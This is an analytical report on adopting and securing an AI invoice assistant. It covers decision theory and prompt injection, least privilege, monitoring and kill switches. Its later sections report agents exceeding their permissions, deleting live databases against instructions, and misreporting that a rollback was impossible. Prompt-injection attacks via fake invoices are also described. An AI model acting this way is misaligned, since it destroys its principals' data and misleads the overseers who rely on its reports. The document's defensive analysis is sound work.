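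An AI invoice assistant is easy to remove in its first week, when nobody at the company knows its faults. Within two years, the company may know the faults well, but the assistant may be hard to remove because the clerks who used to do the work have left and the month-end routine depends on it.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and that finding and undoing it costs little. He also advised keeping several options open instead of relying on one technology. For the invoice company, this might mean a short contract and a clerk who still knows how to process invoices by hand.

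Croy objects that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and that a company cannot decide how much to spend on this without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. Collingridge's advice gives no guidance on the amount if prediction is as hopeless as he believed. Croy replies that people can partly predict the effects of most technologies. People in 1990 could foresee much more about the electric car than people in 1908 could about the car, though not everything. Companies are in a similar position with AI agents, because they already know a good deal about stolen passwords, excessive permissions and careless approvals.

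Collingridge was writing about how society controls technology, and a single company has much less influence. A mid-sized firm's decision to wait or adopt won't change how vendors design agents. But the firm can control how dependent on agents it becomes, so his argument favours adopting them in a way the firm can undo. The argument gives less support to waiting indefinitely, because the firm's software vendors and other suppliers may come to assume that every customer has an agent.

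### The precautionary principle

Some supporters of caution want companies to refuse an AI agent until someone shows that it is safe. This resembles the strong form of the precautionary principle, which lawyers and regulators developed mainly for health and the environment. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) writes that this form puts the burden of proof on those who create potential risks and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely.

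Sunstein rejects this form of the principle because it "leads in no direction at all." Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against unproven risks forbids them all. If the invoice company refuses the assistant, it still faces risks that nobody has ruled out, such as clerks using private chatbots and tired people continuing to approve fake invoices.

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Noah Sachs replies that the principle neither requires removing all risk nor ignores trade-offs. He argues that its main benefit is making firms research the dangers of their products before harm occurs. This matters for agents because the vendor can usually investigate the product more cheaply than each customer can.

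Both scholars have governments in mind, and a government can keep a product off the market until its maker does the research. A mid-sized customer can only decline to buy, and the vendor may not notice. Sachs's argument therefore works better for regulators and very large buyers. A smaller company can still ask the vendor for evidence, but it needs to say what would be enough. A company that demands proof that prompt injection can never succeed will probably never adopt an agent that reads outside mail, but a vendor may be able to prove that a successful injection could not reach the payment software.

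Sunstein's objection is also compatible with a good deal of caution. Every option carries some risk, but the risks differ in size and in whether anyone can undo the damage. The company has to compare them using numbers, even if the numbers are invented.

### A trial, a ban and a wait compared

Suppose the company believes there is a 70% chance that the assistant is sound and a 30% chance that it has a serious flaw. If the company uses it widely from the start, a sound assistant brings in 10 units and a flawed one loses 40, where each unit could be $10,000.

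A trial costs 0.5, plus another 2 if the assistant is flawed. A sound assistant adopted after the trial brings in 9, less than with immediate adoption, because the benefits start later. If the company instead waits until others have revealed whether the assistant is flawed, a sound one brings in 7, and the company never adopts a flawed one.

| Choice | If the assistant is sound (70%) | If it is flawed (30%) | Average |
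|---|---|---|---|
| Wide use now | +10 | −40 | −5 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trial that always finds the flaw | +8.5 | −2.5 | +5.2 |
| Trial that finds the flaw half the time | +8.5 | −22.5 on average | −0.8 |
| Waiting while others reveal everything | +7 | 0 | +4.9 |

The less reliable trial does badly because the company goes on to use the flawed assistant widely whenever the trial misses the flaw. If the trial finds the flaw with probability d, and the company adopts whenever it finds nothing, the average value is

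0.7 × 9 − 0.5 − 0.3 × 2 − 0.3 × 40 × (1 − d) = 5.2 − 12 × (1 − d)

The value of a trial is above zero, the value of refusal, if d is more than about 57%. It is above 4.9, the value of waiting, only if d is more than 97.5%. Between those two thresholds, a trial is better than a permanent ban but worse than waiting for perfect information from others.

A poor trial can also mislead a company that trusts a clean result too readily. If the trial detects half of all flaws, a clean result still leaves about an 18% chance that the assistant is flawed. Adopting it is then slightly better than refusing, but the company would have done better to skip the trial. If the trial detects fewer than 47.5% of flaws, a clean result doesn't justify adoption. The company should then refuse the assistant whatever the result, so the money spent on the trial is wasted.

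The trial must also limit the damage. The example assumes that a flawed assistant causes harm of 2 during the trial. With perfect detection, the trial beats waiting only if that harm stays below 3, and beats refusal only if it stays below about 19. If the assistant can pay real suppliers without approval during the trial, the harm might exceed both limits.

The 30% is a guess, which is the problem Ellsberg raised, but the company may not need to know the exact figure. With these figures, a trial that always finds the flaw is the best choice if the chance of a flaw is between about 4% and 37.5%. Below that range the company should adopt at once, and above it the company should wait. If the trial finds only 80% of flaws, it is the best choice only between about 5% and 12.5%. The more flaws a trial can find, the less the decision depends on knowing the exact odds.

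People design tests around the faults they have thought of, so unimagined harms make high detection rates doubtful. If a trial found 95% of flaws from familiar kinds of serious flaw but only 20% from unfamiliar ones, and the two groups were equally common, it would find 57.5% overall. The trial would then be worth 0.1, barely more than refusal. A company that says it catches 95% of known attacks may be much closer to the break-even point than it thinks.

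The same figures show what Collingridge's advice is worth. If the company spends 1 on keeping its manual process ready, and this cuts the loss from a flawed assistant in wide use from 40 to 15, immediate adoption becomes worth 7 − 4.5 − 1 = 1.5 instead of −5. The spending reduces the average loss by 7.5. If the chance of a flaw were only 3%, the reduction would be 0.75, less than the 1 spent. Deciding whether to spend it therefore requires some ability to predict, as Croy points out.

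### If everyone waits

Waiting yields 4.9 only if the company can learn from others who run the assistant. If nobody else runs it, the company knows no more after a year than it did at the start. Adopting then would yield 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 40 = −7.1, so the company would refuse again and end up with 0. In Fisher's formula, the value of what others reveal is the difference between the average with learning, 4.9, and the best result without learning, 0.

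Suppose four companies can each run a trial that finds the flaw half the time. A single trial is worth −0.8, so no company gains by going first alone, and all four could easily end up waiting and receiving nothing. If all four ran trials and shared the results after a year before deciding, at least one would find the flaw about 94% of the time, and each company would gain 4.9 − 1.1 − 0.75 = 3.05 on average. A company that ran no trial and read the other three companies' results would do better still, with 3.4.

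This is the free-rider problem, in which people benefit from an effort without contributing to it. Gordon told the House subcommittee that it is common in groups that share security information, because members reveal a little in the hope of learning a lot. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues avoid the problem in the example of the 85% forecast by assuming that the group admits only companies willing to report their breaches in detail.

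The gain from sharing also depends on the four trials missing flaws independently. If all four companies use the same checklist, they may all miss the same flaw, and four clean results would provide little more evidence of safety than one.

Whether waiting works depends just as much on how honestly other companies report failures. If each of the three other companies keeps half of its discoveries secret, independently of the rest, the company that waits hears of a flaw only about 58% of the time, compared with about 88% if they report everything. If it then adopts because it has heard of no flaw, it loses about 0.16 on average instead of gaining 3.4. Companies have obvious reasons to publicise their successes and keep failures quiet.

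Most of the British financial firms that the Bank of England surveyed already have agents, so universal waiting does not seem to be the problem at present, and a cautious company has plenty of others to learn from. But it may not hear what went wrong. The experience also may not transfer, because very few of those firms gave their agents much autonomy. For example, a bank whose agent only drafts reports learns little about letting an agent pay invoices.

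Other companies' reports would also miss some flaws, so a trial can be the better choice without finding them all. In the example, the trial is better unless those reports would reveal flaws at least 2.5 percentage points more often than the trial would. If each would reveal 70% of serious flaws, the trial is slightly better than waiting because the company gets the benefits sooner.

### Whether use is the only teacher

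Supporters of adoption say that an organisation can learn the unknown risks of AI agents only by using them. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, offers some support for this at the scale of a whole society. It explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life.

The claim is too strong when applied to a single company. A security tester found the Copilot assistant that exposed every employee's salary, and Cisco's researchers discovered the malicious OpenClaw extension by testing it. A company can also learn by reading carefully about other companies' accidents. It doesn't need to repeat Amazon's outage to learn that an agent with the wrong permissions can delete a live environment.

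A company can also look for rare faults by testing an assistant on the company's own records without letting it take any action. If a fault affects one invoice in 10,000, a live trial with 1,000 invoices has less than a 10% chance of encountering it. Reaching the 57% detection rate in the worked example would take about 8,400 invoices, or two months of invoices for a company that receives 50,000 a year. Reaching 97.5% would take about 36,900, or nearly nine months of invoices. Replaying all of last year's invoices on an isolated computer would give a better than 99% chance of finding the fault, if someone checks the results and those invoices include the kind that triggers it.

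Testing on last year's invoices has a serious limitation, because old records cannot contain an attack invented next spring or a new supplier whose contract has two contradictory amendments. Testers can write such cases, but only if they think of them. Laboratory tests can also cause harm, as they did when OpenAI's models got out of a controlled environment and into Hugging Face.

Live use shows how people behave around an agent better than a short test does. A manager told Thurner and colleagues that staff gradually stop reviewing a model's work, but clerks who know they are in a two-week test will probably read every payment request carefully. Attackers also have little reason to study an assistant that controls no money. A company that wants to know whether its approval step still works after six months of correct invoices will have to run the assistant for six months, or find another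 company that has done so and will share the results.

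## Limiting what a deployed agent can do

A company that runs the invoice assistant, even in a trial, can watch it and shut it down if something goes wrong. But agents sometimes act faster than people can review their actions, a problem the NCSC raised in May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The company therefore also has to decide beforehand what the assistant can read, change and send. When making that decision, some security leaders treat an agent as another application, some as an employee or insider, and some as an untrusted outsider.

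### Application, employee or outsider

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies compare agents to applications. They argue that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems that face many of the usual threats, so organisations should protect them within existing security frameworks. The invoice company would list the assistant in its software inventory, test it before release, keep it updated and give it an account with fixed permissions.

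Conventional software follows steps that its developers wrote. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for CISOs, describes a hypothetical invoice agent that notices a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Conventional software would stop there, because its rules do not cover renewals. The agent might decide to pay for the renewal so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount could be within its limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a new contract.

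An employee would probably recognise the new commitment and ask a manager. Many security leaders still find the comparison with staff useful. Cisco Talos points out that no company gives a new employee access to all its data. According to *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026), the cloud provider AWS interviewed 154 executives about AI, and its report recommends treating an agent's early months "like probation for a new hire". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service employee who can give refunds, but only up to a limit set by the employer's software, because some customers will lie. On this view, the invoice assistant should have a role, a spending limit and a second approval for large payments.

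The comparison between an agent and a clerk fails if the company copies the clerk's role too closely. Clerks often have more access than any one task requires, because their employer relies on their judgement and their wish to keep the job. An agent has no job to lose, and it can repeat a mistake across thousands of invoices before anyone notices.

Security teams can also treat the agent as an insider who might do harm, as most companies in the Trellix survey did. The six agencies warn that an attacker can use a compromised agent's legitimate access to steal data while the agent appears to work normally. This is a reason to limit how much data one account can export and to look for unusual behaviour. But an agent's steps vary even when nothing is wrong, so unusual behaviour is harder to define for an agent than for a clerk.

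The strictest comparison treats the agent as an outsider. In the NCSC blog post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C recommends that when an LLM processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of an online discussion between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. No company would let a stranger who emails it use its payment software, so an LLM reading that email should not be able to use it either.

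Applied literally, this rule would make the invoice assistant almost useless, since a stranger can't look up contracts. Companies use such an assistant because they want to give it some authority. But the comparison with a stranger is still the best guide to what the assistant should be able to do while it reads outside mail, because of the way LLMs process text.

### Instructions and data in one stream

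When the assistant handles an invoice, the software around it combines the company's instructions, the supplier's email and the contract into one text. The LLM predicts what comes next in this text, but it can't reliably tell which parts came from the company and which came from a stranger, so it may act on a fake invoice's claim that a contract record needs correcting.

Databases had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep the typed text separate so the database never interprets it as a command. In December 2025 David C argued that LLMs have no such separation to enforce, because they only predict the next token. Prompt injection may therefore never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

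OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks later, when it called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" in a post about its Atlas browser, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI sells agents, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem. It continues to work on defences and had just given the browser a model with extra training against such attacks.

Developers can make prompt injection harder by marking outside text as data, training models to give it less weight, or filtering out suspicious messages. Filters that look for known phrases are weak because attackers can reword their messages. OpenAI adds that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people, so a filter has to do something close to detecting a lie. For example, a fraudulent notice that a supplier has changed banks can have the same wording as a real one.

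The newest models resist these attacks much better. In a test that Anthropic commissioned and published in August 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against the automatic safeguard in its coding agent, Claude Code. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, an outside researcher reported getting past the safeguard, according to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026).

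Even without that report, 720 failed attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, if the attempts were independent. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 different malicious emails would have about a 98% chance of at least one success. The attempts also came from only 72 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks than 720 separate scenarios would be. And the test covered coding agents, which read different material from an accounts assistant.

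In its interim advice of August 2026, the NCSC recommends limiting the impact of unintended or malicious activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It also advises against relying solely on an agent's built-in safeguards, according to SC Magazine UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents*. A company that follows this advice would assume that someone will eventually deceive the agent, and would restrict what the agent could do if that happened.

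### The confused deputy

Programs misused their authority on behalf of strangers long before LLMs existed. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the software architect Norm Hardy, describes an incident at Tymshare, which rented out time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, which also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. To let it save the statistics, staff gave it permission to write to files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records.

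Users could tell the compiler where to save a report about their program, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system allowed the request, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and no way to specify which one it was using. The code that saved the report was correct when written, but it became dangerous when someone gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose.

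The invoice assistant could become a confused deputy in the same way. A stranger who emails an invoice has no right to change a contract record, but the assistant may have that right and use it at the stranger's request. The six agencies also call their hypothetical purchasing agent a confused deputy.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file and receive another from the user for the report. A user without permission to use the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

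David C argues that programmers can fix a conventional confused deputy, but that LLMs are "inherently confusable". Programmers can make a compiler use the user's permission when it writes the user's report, but they can't be as certain that an LLM will keep the company's instructions separate from a stranger's. A company can still choose which capabilities the LLM receives. If the assistant has read-only access to just one supplier's contract while it handles that supplier's invoice, a malicious invoice can't make it alter the contract or open another supplier's, even if it completely deceives the LLM.

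### Limits outside the model

Instructing the assistant never to change bank details would probably help, but that instruction would be part of the same text as the stranger's email. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AWS and the security training organisation SANS describe such instructions as suggestions. They recommend default-deny, in which a system refuses every action that nobody has specifically allowed. AWS's report on its interviews likewise advises setting security limits outside the agent.

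Each agent needs its own identity so that a company's systems can recognise it and apply these limits. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) finds that many agents use shared credentials or the permissions of whoever created them. If the invoice assistant used a clerk's login, the payment software could not give it a lower limit than the clerk, and the company could not block it without locking the clerk out. The six agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, keeping a registry of approved agents and denying access to all others. OpenAI would also link each action to the specific task and the person who requested it.

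Giving an agent its own identity prevents little harm by itself, since the agent can still have too much access. Least privilege limits that access to what the task requires. The agencies give two examples of excessive access: a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only one user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The invoice assistant needs to read the accounts mailbox and the supplier contracts but not personnel files, and it can prepare a payment without having the right to release it.

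In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% of organisations said their agents occasionally or sometimes exceed their intended permissions, and only 8% said they never do. Some agents may have broken through technical barriers, but others probably used access that the company had granted without thinking through the consequences. One of the Alliance's examples is a purchasing agent that should only suggest suppliers but emails one to ask for a quote, which it could do only because someone had given it a way to send email.

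OpenAI advises placing each limit as close as possible to the harm it should prevent. The spending limit therefore belongs in the payment software, which will enforce it whatever the assistant has read. The software could also reject any payment without a matching purchase order, which would stop the unapproved subscription renewal even though the vendor and amount were acceptable.

Short-lived credentials limit how long someone can misuse an agent's access. In OpenAI's design, the assistant would start each task with a token that records the task's purpose, then exchange it for narrower credentials that soon expire. The Drift thieves exported data over ten days, so tokens that expired within an hour would have been much less useful to them unless they could keep stealing new ones. But short lifetimes do little against prompt injection, because a hijacked assistant can act within minutes,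 before its credentials expire.

Systems also need to check an agent's permissions each time it acts. The six agencies describe a customer-support agent that checks its permissions only when it starts. An attacker who compromises one of its components can use sensitive account functions because the agent still relies on its earlier authorisation.

A list of approved tools controls what the agent can use. The agencies recommend listing specific versions as well as names, because attackers publish malicious tools under names that resemble legitimate ones. An agent may also choose a tool because of its persuasive description, so the agencies suggest standard descriptions without sales language. A company with such a list could have kept out the malicious OpenClaw extension, unless its reviewers had approved the extension because so many people had downloaded it.

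Approval can also go out of date, as it did with Hardy's compiler. A read-only connection to the contract archive may gain the ability to edit after an update. OpenAI recommends blocking new functions until someone has reviewed them, and testing tools in combination. A tool that reads contracts and a tool that sends email might each look acceptable, but together they can leak confidential prices.

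Companies can isolate an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can reach only certain files, programs and network addresses. The invoice assistant's sandbox might allow connections only to the mailbox, the contract archive and the payment software. The agencies also want agents to have no write access to logs, so that a hijacked agent cannot delete the evidence. Buyers should check that the sandbox exists, because OpenAI warns that the software connecting a model to its tools does not necessarily isolate the model. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face.

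With these limits in place, a company can try to identify the most serious thing an agent can do before someone or something else has to make a decision, which OpenAI calls the maximum completed effect. For the original invoice assistant, this may be leaking confidential prices by email, because an employee approves its payments but not its emails.

### Three dangerous capabilities together

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the danger of combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the content, and the agent may follow them and send the private data out. Willison doubts that filters can make the combination safe. Vendors often advertise catching 95% of attacks, a rate he considers "very much a failing grade" in web security because attackers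 can keep trying.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. It needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

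The two rules differ on actions that do not send data anywhere. Suppose the invoice assistant can read outside mail and edit contract records but cannot contact anyone outside the company. It lacks the third part of Willison's trifecta, so a malicious invoice could not make it leak prices. But the invoice could make it replace a supplier's bank details, and the next payment meant for that supplier would go to a thief. Meta's rule covers this case, so it is better suited to an assistant that deals with money.

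The original invoice assistant breaks both rules because it has all three capabilities and the employee approves only its payments. The company could remove any one of the three capabilities.

If the company removed untrusted content, the assistant would handle invoices only from suppliers the company already trusts, and a clerk would handle those from new suppliers. A known email address is weak protection, since an attacker could forge it or break into the supplier's mailbox. The company could instead ask suppliers to enter amounts and reference numbers in an online form, which leaves little room for hidden instructions. But then clerks would no longer need the assistant to read invoices in hundreds of layouts, and ordinary software could do much of the remaining work.

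If the company removed the assistant's access to private data and sensitive systems, the assistant could still copy invoice details into a list and acknowledge receipt. It could not compare the price with the contract or prepare a payment, so the clerks would type less but still have to do all the checking. The accounts mailbox is also private, so the company would have to pass messages to the assistant one at a time and clear its memory between them.

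If the company stopped the assistant from contacting outsiders or changing records, the assistant could still read the invoice and the contract and tell a clerk whether they match. The clerk would then write to the supplier, correct the records and enter the payment. The company would lose the time the assistant saves on those steps, and those steps would no longer happen overnight. For most companies this is probably the best of the three choices, because the assistant would still do the slow work of reading and comparing.

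Willison also thinks outward communication is usually the easiest part to restrict. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits the network requests an attacker could use to receive stolen data. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said it has "some tradeoffs on functionality and utility" and suits people at higher risk, according to Willison. The setting does not stop malicious text from distorting ChatGPT's answers. Similarly, a fake invoice could still cause the restricted assistant to report that the bank details match the contract, and a clerk who trusted the report would pay the thief.

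The company could avoid some of this loss by splitting the work. One agent would read the email and return only the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount. An ordinary program would check the format, look up the contract price and prepare a payment to the bank account in the contract, ignoring any account number in the email. The stranger's text would never reach anything with access to contracts or payments. The attacker could still supply a false amount, but the program would compare it with the contract. This works for fixed prices, but less well when discounts depend on how someone interprets a clause, because an ordinary program can't interpret it.

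Both rules are mainly about attackers, but agents can also do harm without them. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) warned about this in August, after ABC News reported that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system. Its user wanted classes but had not explicitly approved how the assistant got them. It booked further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal. The gym's system could have prevented the harm by refusing to let one customer's assistant change another customer's booking. Meta describes its rule as a supplement to least privilege and does not claim that it prevents an agent's own mistakes.

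### Whether a restricted agent is worth having

Critics argue that an agent restricted enough to be safe may not be worth having. The Decoder, a technology news site, finds it hard to justify using agents for banking or confidential documents while prompt injection remains unsolved. Bowley thinks people underestimate how much Willison's trifecta restricts the use of agents, as he writes in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*. He lists invoices as private data and suppliers' documents as untrusted inputs, so the objection applies directly to the invoice assistant. If the company has to remove the access that made the assistant attractive, it may have little reason to pay for the assistant.

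Like bans, restrictions can drive people away from the approved agent. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult may push users towards less governed tools. AWS's interviewers found the same problem with slow reviews. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, according to Markovic.

Supporters of supervised use can reply that many useful tasks need little authority. The table divides the assistant's work into steps and shows the worst harm a malicious invoice could cause at each step if the limits hold.

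| Task | Access the assistant needs | Worst result of a malicious invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the supplier, amount and date into a form | The invoice | Wrong details in the form |
| Compare the invoice with the contract | The invoice and one contract, read-only | A false report that they match |
| Draft a reply to the supplier | The same, plus a drafts folder | A misleading or indiscreet reply, if a clerk sends it |
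| Prepare a payment | The same, plus draft payments | A payment to a thief, if a clerk approves it |
| Pay and send email without approval | Full use of the payment software and mailbox | Money or confidential prices lost before anyone notices |

How strong the reply is depends on where the savings come from. Suppose the assistant saves $200,000 a year, $170,000 from reading, comparing and drafting, and $30,000 from making payments without approval. Letting it pay without approval is worthwhile only if that adds less than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a $3 million loss. A company that can't estimate the chance that closely could require approval and keep 85% of the savings. If the two amounts were reversed, the critics would be right, because the restricted assistant would save only $30,000, perhaps less than it costs to set up and supervise.

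Most of the financial firms in the British survey run agents without giving them a high degree of autonomy. This fits the reply, but it does not show that those agents earn back their cost.

A restricted agent also has to be better than the alternatives. The six agencies advise organisations to consider other solutions, such as dropping a low-value process. They also advise keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which makes even the contract comparison doubtful because the prices are confidential. If a supplier sends the same form every month, conventional software can read it, and a hidden sentence in the form won't change what that software does. The assistant is most useful for irregular invoices and contracts in ordinary prose.

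Some work needs all three of Meta's properties and must happen too quickly for anyone to approve it. An agent that settles disputed bills by email at night, for example, would have to read strangers' messages, consult contracts and commit the company's money. The company could cap each settlement at an amount it can afford to lose and leave larger disputes for the morning. David C concludes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

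## Watching, stopping and reversing a deployed agent

Permissions limit what the invoice assistant can reach, but it can still make mistakes with the access it has. Once it is running, the company needs to be able to see what it does, stop it in time, undo its actions and determine who is responsible for them. A company can have any one of these abilities without the others.

Suppose the assistant starts emailing one supplier's confidential prices to 40 other suppliers. The logs may record every message but go unread until Monday. If an alarm goes off after the fifth email, an employee can stop the other 35 but can't recall the first five. A complete record also doesn't settle whether the finance department, the security team or the vendor has to answer to the supplier.

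### How often agents exceed their scope

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence, which sells protection for applications and AI agents. Mascellino (2026) reports the results in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. The 65% combines the 29% who had seen an agent act beyond its intended scope with a measurable impact and the roughly 36% who had caught a near miss before it did material harm.

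All respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were already deploying or evaluating agents. According to TechInformed, EMA did not break the impacts down by type or severity, so a minor duplicate payment could count the same as a major leak.

As with unapproved tools, the share of organisations affected depends on how many agents each one uses. If each agent independently has a 10% chance of exceeding its scope, an organisation with ten agents has a 65% chance of at least one case. With 100 agents and a 1% chance each, the figure is 63%. The survey therefore does not show how likely a single invoice assistant is to exceed its scope.

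Other surveys give very different figures. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which the agent-security company Zenity commissioned, puts the share at 53%. Cawley's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (2026) reports that more than half of UK firms had an agent affect their business or customers in this way. But in Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2026), a survey of 459 professionals, only 13% reported that an agent had exceeded its authorised scope in the past 12 months. Even if all of them worked at the 64% of organisations that had deployed AI, the share there would be only about 20%. Part of the difference may be because Kiteworks offered this as one item in a list of incidents, while EMA's 65% includes near misses.

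### Seeing what an agent does

A company cannot monitor an agent it does not know about, and 47% of EMA's respondents had no automated central inventory of their agents. The company also needs a record of each step a known agent takes. For the invoice assistant, the record would show which emails and contracts it opened, which tools it used and what it changed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend monitoring these internal steps as well as the final output. A payment request can look correct even if the assistant searched through unrelated contracts to produce it.

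The record should come from the mailbox and the payment software, not just from the assistant. The six agencies warn that some AI systems have given false information about their actions, and they advise checking agents' reports against system logs. They also acknowledge that these logs can be so long and repetitive that people struggle to find what matters.

Software can search the logs and raise alarms automatically, but most alarms will be false if real incidents are rare. If a company processes 50,000 invoices a year and the software wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 250 false alarms, or one every working day. If someone hijacked the assistant once that year, the real alarm would be one of 251. A team that shut the assistant down every time would soon want to switch off the alarm. The company could instead hold each flagged payment for a clerk to review, and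 shut the assistant down only on stronger evidence, such as an attempt to change many contract records at once.

Monitoring also has to catch problems before outsiders do. Seven of EMA's 202 respondents said customers or partners were most often the first to tell them that an agent had acted outside its scope.

### Observing without being able to stop

In December 2025 Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling sensitive data, argued that companies had invested in watching agents but not in stopping them. Its *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025) surveyed 225 security, IT and risk leaders and found that 59% had a human in the loop and 58% had continuous monitoring. Only 40% had a kill switch to terminate a misbehaving agent quickly, and 37% had purpose binding, which restricts an agent to authorised tasks. Kiteworks describes this as a gap of 15 to 20 points between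 observing and acting.

The size of the gap between watching and stopping controls depends on which ones are compared. Human in the loop and purpose binding are 22 points apart, but Kiteworks also counted data minimisation (56%) as watching and network isolation (45%) as stopping, and these are only 11 points apart. The grouping is also debatable, because a human in the loop can stop an agent as well as watch it, for example by refusing to approve a payment.

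Kiteworks' larger survey, from the second quarter of 2026, did not find the same gap. In it, 31% of companies monitored AI behaviour, 30% had humans review high-risk actions and 30% had kill switches. The gap closed because the figures for watching were about half those in the earlier survey, not because more companies could stop their agents. So many companies are unlikely to have given up monitoring within months. More probably, the surveys reached different people or asked different questions.

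The newer report also gives a figure of 21% for kill switches in another passage, and 49% of its respondents could not name their log-management system without asking a colleague. The two surveys are therefore weak evidence for the size of the gap, but most organisations in both lacked a kill switch.

Even companies with a kill switch may not know whether it works. In the 2026 survey, 23% of organisations with AI in production had never tested their ability to terminate an agent. Turning off the invoice assistant might leave payments in the bank's queue, or leave running any agents it had created for parts of the job. A proper stop would also cancel those payments, end those agents and revoke the assistant's credentials.

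Companies can forget to remove an agent's access when they abandon a trial. When EMA asked respondents what had happened to most of their agent pilots that never reached production, 19% said they had been paused indefinitely and 12% said they had been formally discontinued. According to Mascellino, nobody revoked the credentials and live-system access that many of these pilots had received.

### Minutes, hours and seconds

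Only 32% of EMA's respondents could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes. Another 55% could detect one within hours but needed manual steps to contain it.

Agents can do a lot of damage in that time. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation that the coding agent Claude Code deleted files at that speed, or about 466 a second. At that rate, a team that stopped the agent after one minute would have lost about 28,000 files.

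Security vendors often use attackers' speed to make this argument. Frank Balonis, the CISO of Kiteworks, writes in TechInformed that criminals take 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first system they enter, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. These figures, from the security company CrowdStrike, describe intruders, so they don't show how quickly a company's own agent would cause harm by mistake.

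If an agent repeats a harmful action, the damage before someone stops it is roughly

harm = actions per hour × hours until the stop × harm per action

If the assistant sends an email every two seconds and the company needs three hours to stop it, 5,400 emails will go out. Limiting the assistant to 20 emails an hour on the mail server would reduce that to 60, even if the security team responds no faster. The six agencies recommend rate limits partly for this reason.

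A rate limit does not help when one action does all the damage, such as deleting a database or paying a $3 million invoice. The company has to prevent that action, delay it or be able to reverse it.

Many companies let an agent continue after it has left its intended scope. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey that The Paypers describes, 38% of respondents required human approval in such cases, 11% blocked the action automatically, and 24% required only a log entry, which helps with the investigation but doesn't stop the action.

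### Three deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database. By Lemkin's account, the agent had instructions to change nothing without permission. He had no way to stop the deletion, because the ban on changes was only an instruction, which the agent could violate. The agent then reported that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered it.

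PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, had a similar accident on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent used an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions. Within nine seconds the agent had deleted the live database and its backups, which the hosting company Railway kept in the same volume.

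PocketOS could see what had happened, and Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the deletion had already finished. PocketOS could not undo it on its own because its latest usable backup was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

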